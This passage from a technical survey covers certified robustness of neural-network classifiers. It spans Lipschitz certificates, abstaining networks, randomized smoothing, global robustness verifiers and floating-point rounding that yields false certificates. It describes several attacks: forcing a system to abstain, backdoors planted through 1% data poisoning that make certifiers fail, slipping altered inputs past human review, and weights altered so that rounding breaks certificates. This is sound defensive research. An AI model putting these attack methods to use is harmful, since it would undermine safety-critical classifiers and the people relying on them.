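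For the small network in the L-infinity norm, L = 2 × 2 = 4. The first factor is the norm of the first layer, since x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each change by up to 2ε when each input changes by at most ε. The second factor comes from the margin, h1 − h2, which can change by up to twice the largest change in either h1 or h2.

The true constant is 2, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both change by 2ε. For example, raising both inputs by ε raises their sum by 2ε but leaves their difference unchanged. At radius 0.05, the product requires a margin above 0.2, although 0.1 would be enough. The table shows the radius up to which each constant can certify the five inputs from the first section.

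| Input | Margin | True distance to boundary | Radius with L = 4 | Radius with L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| (0.3, 0.11) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Even the true constant gives only a sixth of the real distance at (−1, 0), because the margin is flat around that input while L is set by the margin's steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

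In the L2 norm, the same network has no such gap. Each of its two layers has norm √2, so the product is 2, which is also the true value. The product is exact because the first layer stretches every direction equally. It is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths, multiplied by √2. Many Lipschitz networks use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices for this reason, and most of their published certificates are in the L2 norm.

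The check is almost useless on an ordinarily trained network because the product of the norms is usually very large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

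Developers can keep the network's Lipschitz constant at 1 by penalising weight matrices that aren't orthogonal during training, by using a formula for each matrix that guarantees a norm of at most 1, or by using an optimiser that moves only between orthogonal matrices. A penalty keeps the matrices only close to orthogonal, so the constant can drift above 1. The network also has to learn large margins, or its certificates will be correct but cover only tiny perturbations. To certify perturbations of size up to ε, the loss can penalise every training example whose margin is below √2·ε. The factor √2 appears because the constant limits the combined change in all the scores, and two scores can move in opposite directions.

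Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no Lipschitz constant. They multiply parts of the input by each other, so the output can change faster and faster as the input grows. Several replacements for attention have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certifying an input that may already be altered

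An input to a deployed system may have been altered before it arrived. A certificate for the received input also covers the original, provided the change was no larger than ε. Let x be the original and x′ the altered version. The distance between them is at most ε, so x lies inside the ball of radius ε around x′. The certificate proves that the network assigns the same class to every input in that ball, including x.

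Suppose the system receives (0.3, 0.25) and certifies answer A at radius 0.05. The original input might have been (0.3, 0.2) or (0.27, 0.29), but the network would have answered A to either, so the system doesn't need to identify the original.

Checking each input as it arrives also removes the need to extrapolate from test images, because the certificate holds for that particular input wherever it came from. However, the system needs a fallback for when the check fails.

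### Networks that abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the check into the network as an additional class, "abstain". Its score is the highest that any rival could effectively reach within the ball:

abstain score = largest value, over all rivals i, of: score of i + (Ki + Kj) · ε

Here j is the predicted class, and Ki and Kj are Lipschitz constants for the two scores. The formula covers the worst case, in which the rival's score rises and the predicted class's score falls as fast as they can. If the predicted class's score still exceeds this value, no rival can overtake it inside the ball, and the network answers; otherwise it abstains.

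The third section showed that no useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere, but a network that can abstain can satisfy a weaker property at every input. Leino and colleagues call a network globally robust at radius ε if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. Running the check at radius ε/2 is enough to guarantee this. If the network answers at two inputs that are at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. Both certificates therefore cover the midpoint, so both answers must equal the class there.

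A network that always abstains also satisfies this definition, so the share of inputs that get an answer matters. If both inputs of the small network range from −1 to 1 and the check uses the true constant at radius 0.05, the network abstains on 6.75% of the square, which is exactly the set of inputs that are not locally robust. With L = 4, it abstains on 38.5%. Most of the increase comes from the flat area around (−1, 0), where the margin is exactly 0.2, just short of what the check requires.

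Training can make unnecessary abstentions less likely. Leino and colleagues never mark "abstain" as the correct answer for a training example, so ordinary cross-entropy penalises the network whenever it abstains. Training reduces that loss by increasing the network's margins or lowering its Lipschitz constants. Their method correctly classified 63% of MNIST test images and certified them as robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, more than any earlier method.

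Leino and colleagues proved that using a single constant for the whole input space need not be a serious handicap compared with using a separate constant for each ball. If a network's local constants can certify a finite set of inputs, then another network exists that gives those inputs the same classes and certifies all of them with one global constant. The proof constructs a function whose value grows steadily with distance from the boundary, but it does not show that training will find such a network.

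Abstention is only as reliable as the value of L. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the program that Leino and colleagues published, and Murray showed that rounding while the network runs can also produce false certificates.

### Billion-parameter Lipschitz networks

Early Lipschitz networks were small and performed poorly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The billion-parameter work that Murray cites is *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by adjusting them with small rotations at each training step. This takes less computation than recomputing every matrix from a formula. *LipNeXt* also replaces convolutions, which are hard to keep orthogonal, with an operation that shifts part of the data to neighbouring positions in the image. A shift changes no values, so it preserves lengths exactly.

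These are their results for the largest ImageNet network, with two billion parameters, and for a CIFAR-10 network with 512 million. All radii are in the L2 norm.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained for radius 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255, 55.8% at 108/255 |

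The improvement is large at radius 1 on ImageNet, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison had an ordinary accuracy of 18.8% and a certified accuracy of 14.2%. It is smaller at radius 36/255, where BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had already reached a certified accuracy of 40.7%. BRONet was trained with generated images, which Hu and colleagues did not use for ImageNet, and reached 37.6% without them.

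Larger networks continued to do better. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making each layer four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped up to 64, but doubling that number to 128 left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

These L2 radii are small. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 radius of 36/255 allows a single value to change by 36 brightness levels, or every value by less than a tenth of a level. Changing every value by one full level has an L2 norm of about 1.52, so even a certificate at radius 1 does not cover it. On CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate would need a radius of about 111/255 to cover every L-infinity change of 2/255, so the 92.7% does not mean that certified training now loses almost no accuracy at the L-infinity radii in the earlier table.

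### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the network itself, so it works with any classifier, including very large ones. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift the votes only slightly.

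Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed the standard certificate in 2019. In the form that Brau and colleagues give, the certified L2 radius is

(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA and pB are the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common and second most common classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

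Brau and colleagues show that this is the Lipschitz check in another form. The difference between the two Φ⁻¹ terms acts as the margin, and its Lipschitz constant is 2/σ for any network. More noise lowers the constant but also makes the copies harder to classify.

The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network. The system estimates pA from the votes and uses a lower limit that is correct with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. If σ is 0.5 and the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to class A, the lower limit on pA is 0.001^(1/1,000), or about 0.993. This gives a radius of 1.23 when all the remaining probability is assigned to a single rival class. With 100,000 unanimous copies, which take a hundred times as much computation, the radius increases by only about 55%, to 1.91.

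At this confidence level, a user who certifies 10,000 images can expect up to about ten to have a lower limit on pA that is too high. Those certificates may still be correct, because an image can be robust even when its limit is wrong. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original network, so the deployed system has to use the vote. This takes thousands of runs per input, which may make the method too slow for a real-time system.

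### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who can't change a certified answer may still be able to make the system abstain. In the small network, the input (0.3, 0.18) has a margin of 0.16. With L = 2 and a radius of 0.05, the check requires a margin above 0.1, so the system answers A. If an attacker lowers x2 by 0.05, the margin falls to 0.06 and the system abstains. If the system abstains often enough, the fallback, which may be a human operator or a simpler program, has to handle most inputs.

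This attack is limited when changes stay within the radius. An input that passes the check at radius 2ε has a margin above 2·L·ε, so a change of size ε leaves the margin above L·ε and a system that checks at radius ε still answers. For the CIFAR-10 network with 512 million parameters, certified accuracy is 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at twice that radius. With a check at 36/255, the system therefore abstains on at most 18.3% of unaltered test images, and an attacker limited to changes of that size can raise the share to at most 31.4%. An operator could size the fallback for that load.

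Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied a more powerful attacker, who interferes with training to plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger such as a particular pattern of pixels. This backdoor makes the certifier fail whenever the trigger is present, whether or not the network's answer is right, whereas most backdoors make the network give a wrong answer. Without the trigger the network behaves normally, so an evaluation on clean test images shows nothing unusual.

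Lorenz and colleagues designed two versions of the attack. In the direct version, the victim obtains a finished network from a supplier who controlled its training. In the indirect version, the victim trains the network, but the attacker has slipped poisoned examples into the training data. Poisoning 1% of the data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points across several datasets, network designs and certifiers. The researchers also adapted existing backdoor defences, which had little or no effect.

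The limit at 2ε does not protect against this attack, because a trigger can be large. Earlier researchers used stickers on traffic signs as triggers, and these change an image by far more than any radius in this section. A low Lipschitz constant doesn't prevent a network from learning to give nearly equal scores to images that contain a sticker. Lorenz and colleagues focused on certifiers that use linear bounds, so their figures don't measure how badly the attack would affect a Lipschitz network.

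Supporters of abstention can reply that the attack produces no false certificates. Lorenz and colleagues agree that nobody can break the guarantee of a sound certifier, and a system without a certifier would have answered the same inputs with no guarantee. Leino and colleagues add that an abstaining network is equivalent to any system that returns only the answers it can certify. The attack also requires access to the training data or the supplier, and an attacker with that access could plant an ordinary backdoor instead.

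How convincing these replies are depends on the fallback, meaning what the system does when it abstains. A spam filter can hold uncertain messages for later review, so forced abstention mostly causes delay. An obstacle detector in a moving car has to act at once. If its fallback is a weaker network without certificates, an attacker can cause a wrong answer despite the certificates by forcing the system to abstain and then fooling the fallback. A developer who relies on abstention should therefore test the system with the certifier failing on nearly every input. A sudden rise in abstentions can also warn of an attack, though changed weather or a dirty lens could also cause such a rise.

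## Proving a guarantee for every confident input

A developer can try to prove once, before deployment, that no small change to an input alters its predicted class if the network's confidence on that input is above a fixed threshold. The deployed system then only has to compare the network's confidence with the threshold, instead of verifying each input as it arrives. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs below the threshold, because no useful classifier is robust at its decision boundary.

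The small network from the first section has such a guarantee. A perturbation within radius 0.05 changes m by at most 0.1, so every input with a margin above 0.1 keeps its class. The threshold can't be lower. For example, the input (0.3, 0.149) has a margin of 0.098, and lowering x2 by 0.05 changes its class to B.

The Lipschitz check from the previous section gives this guarantee for every input with a margin above L·ε, but that threshold is often far higher than necessary. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) says that most certifiers work on one input at a time because useful global properties are hard to find. Later researchers tried to prove lower thresholds directly.

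### Three definitions

All three definitions cover pairs of inputs x and x′ in the input set that are at most ε apart, but they differ in which of these pairs they exempt.

- **Margin:** if the margin at x is at least δ, then x and x′ must have the same class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call this δ-global robustness.
- **Asymmetric confidence:** if the confidence at x is above τ, then x and x′ must have the same class. Athavale and colleagues proposed this version in 2024.
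- **Symmetric confidence:** if the confidence is above τ at both x and x′, then they must have the same class. This version comes from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*.

Confidence here is the probability that the softmax function assigns to the predicted class. Softmax raises e to the power of each class score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), so a margin of 0.03 corresponds to a confidence of 50.75%.

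The table applies all three definitions to pairs of inputs to the small network. The radius is 0.05, and the threshold is a margin of 0.03 or the equivalent confidence.

| x and x′ | m at x and x′ | Margin | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.25), (0.3, 0.20) | 0.30, 0.20 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| (0.3, 0.11), (0.3, 0.09) | 0.02, −0.02 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
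| (0.3, 0.14), (0.3, 0.09) | 0.08, −0.02 | violated | violated | allowed |
| (0.3, 0.12), (0.3, 0.08) | 0.04, −0.04 | violated | violated | violated |

The threshold is too low for any of the three properties to hold. The symmetric property holds at a threshold of 0.05, because two inputs in different classes, each with a margin above 0.05, differ in m by more than 0.1. The other two properties need a threshold of 0.1. If both input coordinates range from −1 to 1, the symmetric version exempts about 3.4% of the square and the other two each exempt 6.75%.

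With more than two classes, the same margin can correspond to different levels of confidence. In a ten-class network, a margin of 1 means a confidence of 73% if only one rival class is close, but 23% if all nine are equally close.

The symmetric version resembles the global robustness of Leino and colleagues, with low confidence in place of "abstain". Its proposers argue that the asymmetric version is too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. A system that rejects every answer below 80% confidence would not act on the second answer, so they see no reason to count the pair as a failure.

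### Why two runs are harder than one

In a local robustness proof, the original input and its class are known, so the verifier analyzes one run of the network, on an unknown input in the ball. In a global proof, both inputs are unknown, so the verifier has to compare two runs. Only a pair of runs can violate the property, so researchers call it a two-safety property. Fairness is also a two-safety property when it requires that changing only a person's gender or age never changes the answer.

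The standard approach, self-composition, treats two copies of the network as one larger network with twice as many inputs and ReLUs. An ordinary verifier can then search for a pair of inputs that violates the property. Doubling the number of ReLUs makes verification much harder because it squares the number of possible cases, for example from a million to a trillion.

VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, encodes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and searches for the largest margin at which an input still has a counterexample. The lowest valid threshold lies just above that margin. The solver keeps upper and lower bounds on the threshold, so a user who stops early still gets a range that contains it.

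VHAGaR saves time in two ways. If a change affects only one pixel, many neurons receive the same values in both copies of the network, so the copies can share those neurons' on-off variables. VHAGaR also runs a modified PGD attack on many inputs at once to find inputs with larger margins that still have a counterexample. Together, these steps made it 78.6 times faster than the plain encoding.

VHAGaR can also prove robustness against one specific wrong class. For a 550-neuron digit classifier, with a black square covering part of the image, a margin above 2 was enough to rule out a change from 5 to 4, but ruling out a change from 5 to 0 required a margin above 13.

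The 2024 confidence method also used two copies of the network, which it checked with the verifier Marabou. Marabou can't handle softmax exactly, so Athavale and colleagues approximated it with straight line segments. The error is negligible for two classes but can reach about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. To certify a ten-class network at 90% confidence, the verifier would have to prove the property for approximate confidences as low as 40%. They limited the method to networks with two to five classes.

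### Bounding the difference between two runs

TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale, Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2026, tracks the difference between the two runs as well as the runs themselves. The small network shows why this helps. If x1 and x2 can be anywhere from −1 to 1, interval bounds put m between −2.2 and 1.8 in each run. Subtracting one range from the other allows a difference of up to 4, which is useless. Following the difference through the network gives a much better limit:

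1. Write d1 and d2 for the differences in x1 and x2 between the runs. Each is at most 0.05 in size, wherever the inputs lie.
2. The sum x1 + x2 differs by d1 + d2, and x1 − x2 differs by d1 − d2. Each of these is at most 0.1 in size.
3. A ReLU passes on somewhere between none and all of a difference. One valid approximation is half the difference plus an error of at most 0.05. So h1 differs by 0.5·(d1 + d2) + e1, and h2 by 0.5·(d1 − d2) + e2.
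4. Subtracting these shows that m differs by d2 + e1 − e2, which is at most 0.15.

This proves the asymmetric property for margins above 0.15 and the symmetric one for margins above 0.075. The true limit on the difference is 0.1, so the approximation loses some precision. The verifier can recover it by splitting the problem into cases. When both ReLUs pass their inputs through in both runs, for example, m differs by exactly 2·d2, which is at most 0.1.

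TwoSafe stores these formulas as zonotopes. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that range from −1 to 1. Numbers that share a variable change together, so the zonotope records how they depend on each other. TwoSafe keeps one zonotope for each of the two runs and a third for the difference between them.

The inputs need care, because the two runs must be close together but not identical. For an input between −1 and 1 and a radius of 0.05, TwoSafe writes

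x = 0.975·s + 0.025·p

x′ = 0.975·s + 0.025·q

where s, p and q each range from −1 to 1. The shared variable s puts both inputs in the same neighbourhood, and p and q move them separately, by at most 0.05 relative to each other. Athavale and colleagues call the result a differential halo zonotope. They proved with the proof checker Isabelle that it contains every allowed pair and no others.

Simpler encodings fail. If both runs use the same formula for their input, the verifier considers only pairs of identical inputs and may accept a false property as proven. If x′ is defined as x plus a separate change, it can fall outside the permitted range and produce invalid counterexamples.

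Splitting can cause a similar error. Cutting the input range at zero for both runs would miss the pair 0.01 and −0.01, because the two inputs are on opposite sides of the cut. TwoSafe instead splits the range of s, p or q, so the two halves overlap slightly and every pair falls in at least one of them.

At the output, TwoSafe uses a linear-programming solver to check, for each pair of different classes, whether the first run could confidently give one class while the second gives the other. A confidence above τ requires a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for 90%. TwoSafe imposes this margin on both runs for the symmetric property and on only the first for the asymmetric one. If the solver rules out every pair, the property holds.

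### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, with a limit of two hours per proof. The networks predict whether law students will pass the bar exam, classify particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), give collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu), and recognise human activities from wearable sensors (HAR). The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which each proof succeeded. The team tested no threshold below 60%.

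| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300, in six layers of 50 | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

By their count, the 2024 tool had handled at most 15 ReLUs, though the 2024 paper describes its networks as having up to 50 neurons. On the three larger networks, that tool timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples. The advance is specific to softmax confidence, since VHAGaR had already analysed a network with 2,077 neurons using the margin version.

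Size alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is. Every successful HAR proof took less than 13 seconds and needed no splitting, possibly in part because the network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights. The symmetric ACAS Xu proof at 60% took almost the full two hours and needed 168,798 splits.

For HAR at radius 0.01 and 60% confidence, TwoSafe found a pair of inputs that violates the symmetric property. The same pair also violates the asymmetric property, on which TwoSafe had run out of memory.

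"Every input" in these results means every input in a box the user chose. For HAR, the box is the whole normalised input space, and a radius of 0.01 is 1/200 of each sensor's range. For ACAS Xu, the box is a narrow slice in which three of the five inputs vary by less than 0.1 on the normalised scale.

### Are networks unsure near their boundaries?

All three definitions assume that a network is confident only away from its decision boundary. The margin is zero at the boundary, but nothing limits how steeply it can rise on either side.

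Multiplying both class scores of the small network by 100 doesn't change its answers or boundaries. But for an input 0.05 from the boundary at x2 = 0.1, the margin grows from 0.1 to 10 and the confidence rises from 52.5% to 99.995%. Both confidence properties now fail at a threshold of 99%.

Dividing the scores by 100 instead keeps the confidence below 51% on the whole square from −1 to 1. Any property with a threshold of 51% is then vacuously true because it covers no input. A confidence threshold is therefore not very informative unless the developer also reports how many real inputs exceed it.

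Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's measurements on handwritten-digit classifiers allow such a comparison. In the table, 100% is the largest margin that any possible image can reach. The third column shows the range containing the lowest valid threshold, and the last shows the largest margin on any image in the dataset. The thresholds are averages over pairs of classes, so some classes do better than the table shows.

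| Network | L-infinity radius | Lowest valid threshold | Most confident dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 neurons | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| 2,077 neurons | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| 100 neurons, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| 100 neurons, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |

For the 550-neuron network at radius 0.1, the solver found inputs that had counterexamples even though their margins were far larger than that of any real digit. A threshold high enough to exclude these inputs also excludes the typical dataset image. At radius 0.05, however, some real images have margins above the thresholds for the 2,077-neuron network and the adversarially trained one.

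Some of the 2024 confidence results may be empty too. Athavale and colleagues reported that the Adult (income prediction) and law-school networks were robust for confidence values above 50%. Both networks have two classes, so their confidence is never below 50%. If the proofs hold with the threshold set at exactly 50%, they cover every input except exact ties, so each network must give the same answer to any two inputs connected by a continuous path.

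They also reported that a credit-risk network was robust at 75% confidence for all input distances. If those distances span the whole input space and the network classified even one input with more than 75% confidence, every other input would have to be in the same class. Since the network predicts two different classes, no input's confidence would be able to exceed 75%.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledged that a low-confidence network can be vacuously safe, and pointed to research on calibration, which tries to make confidence match accuracy. But calibration is averaged over ordinary data, so a well-calibrated network can still be very confident at some inputs close to a decision boundary. TwoSafe runs a simple check for vacuous results by looking for an input that reaches the confidence threshold. It found one for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may not cover any inputs.

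### Sampling instead of proving

A digit classifier's most confident failures may be images that no one would recognise as digits. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by limiting its guarantee to inputs likely to occur.

Their method draws a large random sample of realistic inputs. For each one, it records the network's confidence and uses an attack or a local verifier to estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample. If no sampled input with confidence of at least κ has a counterexample closer than ρ, then, with high probability, such failures are rare among all confident inputs from the same source.

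With the stricter settings, the sample contains 989,534 inputs. With 99% probability, the following holds for every radius and every threshold that at least about 1% of inputs reach: if the sample contains no failure, fewer than 1% of the inputs above that threshold fail. The required sample size does not depend on the number of inputs, the number of classes or the size of the network.

Much of the sample is needed to cover all thresholds and radii at once. For one threshold and one radius chosen in advance, 459 confident inputs without a failure would support the same 1% limit.

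Blohm and colleagues applied the method to networks with up to 9.5 million parameters. They then checked the guarantees against separate test images and found them consistent in 211 of 230 runs. With a 1% chance of error per run, only two or three runs should have been inconsistent, but 19 were. They suggest that the samples, which they made by adding noise to validation images, did not always match the test data.

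Such mismatches matter a great deal. Their own theorem shows that if the sampled and real distributions differ by Λ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, the limit on failures becomes

(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ)

A difference of only 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%.

The guarantee also allows failures. If a system receives 10,000 confident inputs a day, a 1% limit permits up to 100 of them to have a counterexample within the radius, and an attacker can look for those inputs. When the distances come from PGD, as they did for the largest networks, the guarantee covers only failures that PGD can find.

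*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) samples inputs from a probabilistic program, a generator whose structure an expert designs to produce meaningful examples of each class. It also counts an input as robust if the share of points in its ball that fail is below a chosen tolerance. In the small network, about 1% of the ball of radius 0.7 around (−1, 0) fails, so that input would count as robust at a tolerance of 2%. This may be acceptable against random noise, but an attacker needs only one failing point.

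### Confidently wrong answers and exempted inputs

As with local robustness, if the network is confidently wrong about an image, a margin or asymmetric proof guarantees the same mistake throughout the ball around that image. Only labelled test data can show how often this happens.

The symmetric version allows another kind of error. Suppose the small network uses the symmetric threshold, a margin of 0.05, and sends every input with a smaller margin to a human reviewer. The input (0.3, 0.11) has a margin of 0.02 for class A, so it goes to the reviewer. An attacker who lowers x2 by 0.05 changes the answer to B with a margin of 0.08, and the system accepts that answer without review. The symmetric property permits this because the original input was not confident. The argument about the dog and the cat covers only attacks that start from a confident answer.

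The asymmetric version rules out this change of class because it requires both inputs to have the same class if either is confident. At its threshold of 0.1, the altered input would still go to the reviewer. But an attacker can sometimes avoid review under this version too. The input (0.3, 0.09) has a margin of 0.02 for class B, and lowering x2 by 0.05 raises the margin to 0.12, which is above the threshold. The network still chooses B, but if the correct class is A, a reviewer no longer has the chance to catch the mistake. A system that relies on human review should use the asymmetric version where it can, and should not treat high confidence as evidence that nobody has altered the input.

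An attacker can also push a confident input below the threshold, just as they can force a network to abstain. The developer therefore needs a fallback, either a person or a second program, for inputs below the threshold. The proof about confident inputs does not cover that fallback.

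## Matching the proof to the arithmetic of the deployed network

Nearly all the proofs described so far, including the threshold proofs in the previous section, assume that a network adds and multiplies exactly. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. A proof that is correct for the network as a mathematical function can therefore be false for the program that runs.

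### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary, with a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent. Single precision (float32), the usual default in machine-learning libraries, keeps 24 significant bits, and double precision (float64) keeps 53.

With 24 bits of precision, a computer can store every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above it. The sum 2^24 + 1 is halfway between two storable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2^24, so subtracting 2^24 then gives 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues use sums like these to show that the result depends on both the precision and the order of operations.

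| Sum, worked out from left to right | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 | 0 | 0 |

The person who deploys a network rarely chooses the order of its arithmetic operations. The order depends on the processor, the numerical library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On parallel hardware, it can change between runs.

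Rounding can also break an obvious mathematical property. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two single-precision inputs for which it does. At 15 the result is 0.9375, and at about 15.0000029 it is 0.93749994. The larger input gives the smaller result because the sum in the denominator rounds up.

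Errors of this size matter only when the margin is equally small. For example, the small network from the first section could receive x1 ≈ 0.29999998 and x2 ≈ 0.10000001, where single precision can store both exact values. The exact margin is about 0.000000015, so the output should be A. In single precision, x1 + x2 falls halfway between two storable numbers and rounds down by the same amount as the margin. The computed margin m is therefore exactly 0, and the running network outputs B.

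### The first systematic false certificates

A robustness certificate for an input is false if the deployed network classifies another input in the certified ball differently. Users had noticed occasional wrong results from verifiers, but Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to search for such errors systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

They started from a weakness that affects every complete verifier for exact arithmetic. As an input moves gradually from a point where the network is robust to one that the network puts in another class, the smallest margin in the ball around the input changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but arbitrarily small. The robustness property still holds there, so a complete verifier has to prove it, but a rounding error larger than the margin can change the class.

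To find such inputs, Jia and Rinard took images that the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed them until the verdict was about to change. They then used the verifier to find the point in the ball with the smallest margin. From there, they randomly changed pixels by around 0.0000002 until the running network gave a different class.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five implementations of the same network, all available in the PyTorch library. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced a false certificate, with at least one for each implementation on each dataset. An implementation based on the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions quickly but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. They attribute the cases where their search failed to verifier timeouts and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the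 implementation's.

A loose verifier was harder to exploit in this way. CROWN, the linear-relaxation method, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed versions, because its bounds were too low to prove a property that was only just true. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, CROWN certified a network that failed under all five implementations.

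Jia and Rinard reject verifying at radius 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the error has no fixed size and some networks can make it much larger. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, reached the same conclusion about programs that compute a safe radius for each input. Rounding in that computation can make the radius too large, and subtracting a small constant does not, in general, make the radius sound. They instead replace every number in the computation with an interval whose ends are rounded outwards.

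### False certificates from the Lipschitz check

The Lipschitz check certifies an input when its margin exceeds L·ε. Since L is usually much larger than necessary, the check might seem to leave enough slack to cover rounding. Murray tested this with Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier, which computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network itself.

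Murray used DeepFool and bisection to find points very close to the decision boundaries of three ordinary single-precision networks. The search found false certificates for all three, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. The radii were tiny and changed with the number format.

| Format | Significant bits | Largest relative error of one rounding | L2 radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
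| float16 | 11 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 53 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Certificates at a radius of a millionth aren't used in practice, so Murray next tested common radii: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For every certified test image, a PGD attack searched the ball for another valid 8-bit image that the network classified differently, and found none. A false certificate at these radii would require rounding errors larger than all the slack in the check, and the errors in ordinary single-precision networks are far too small. Because a PGD search can miss counterexamples, this result is strong evidence that the certificates hold but doesn't prove it.

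The result changed when Murray altered the weights, as a malicious supplier could. The altered networks computed almost the same function as the originals and had the same Lipschitz constants, but very large numbers now passed through them. These numbers would cancel before the output in exact arithmetic, but in single precision they left rounding errors about a million times larger than before.

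| Dataset | L2 radius | Certified test images with a counterexample | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are lower limits, because the attack may have missed some. The problem is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the other two altered networks lost less than two percentage points.

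### Why a larger Lipschitz constant does not help

The small network shows the same effect when x1 is very large. When x1 is larger than x2, x1 cancels and m is 2·x2 − 0.2. Near 4,000,000, single precision can store only multiples of 0.25. At (4,000,000, 0.13), the computer rounds x1 + x2 to 4,000,000.25 and x1 − x2 to 3,999,999.75, so the computed m is 0.3 instead of 0.06 and the answer is A. At (4,000,000, 0.12), both results round to 4,000,000, so the computed m is −0.2 instead of 0.04 and the answer is B.

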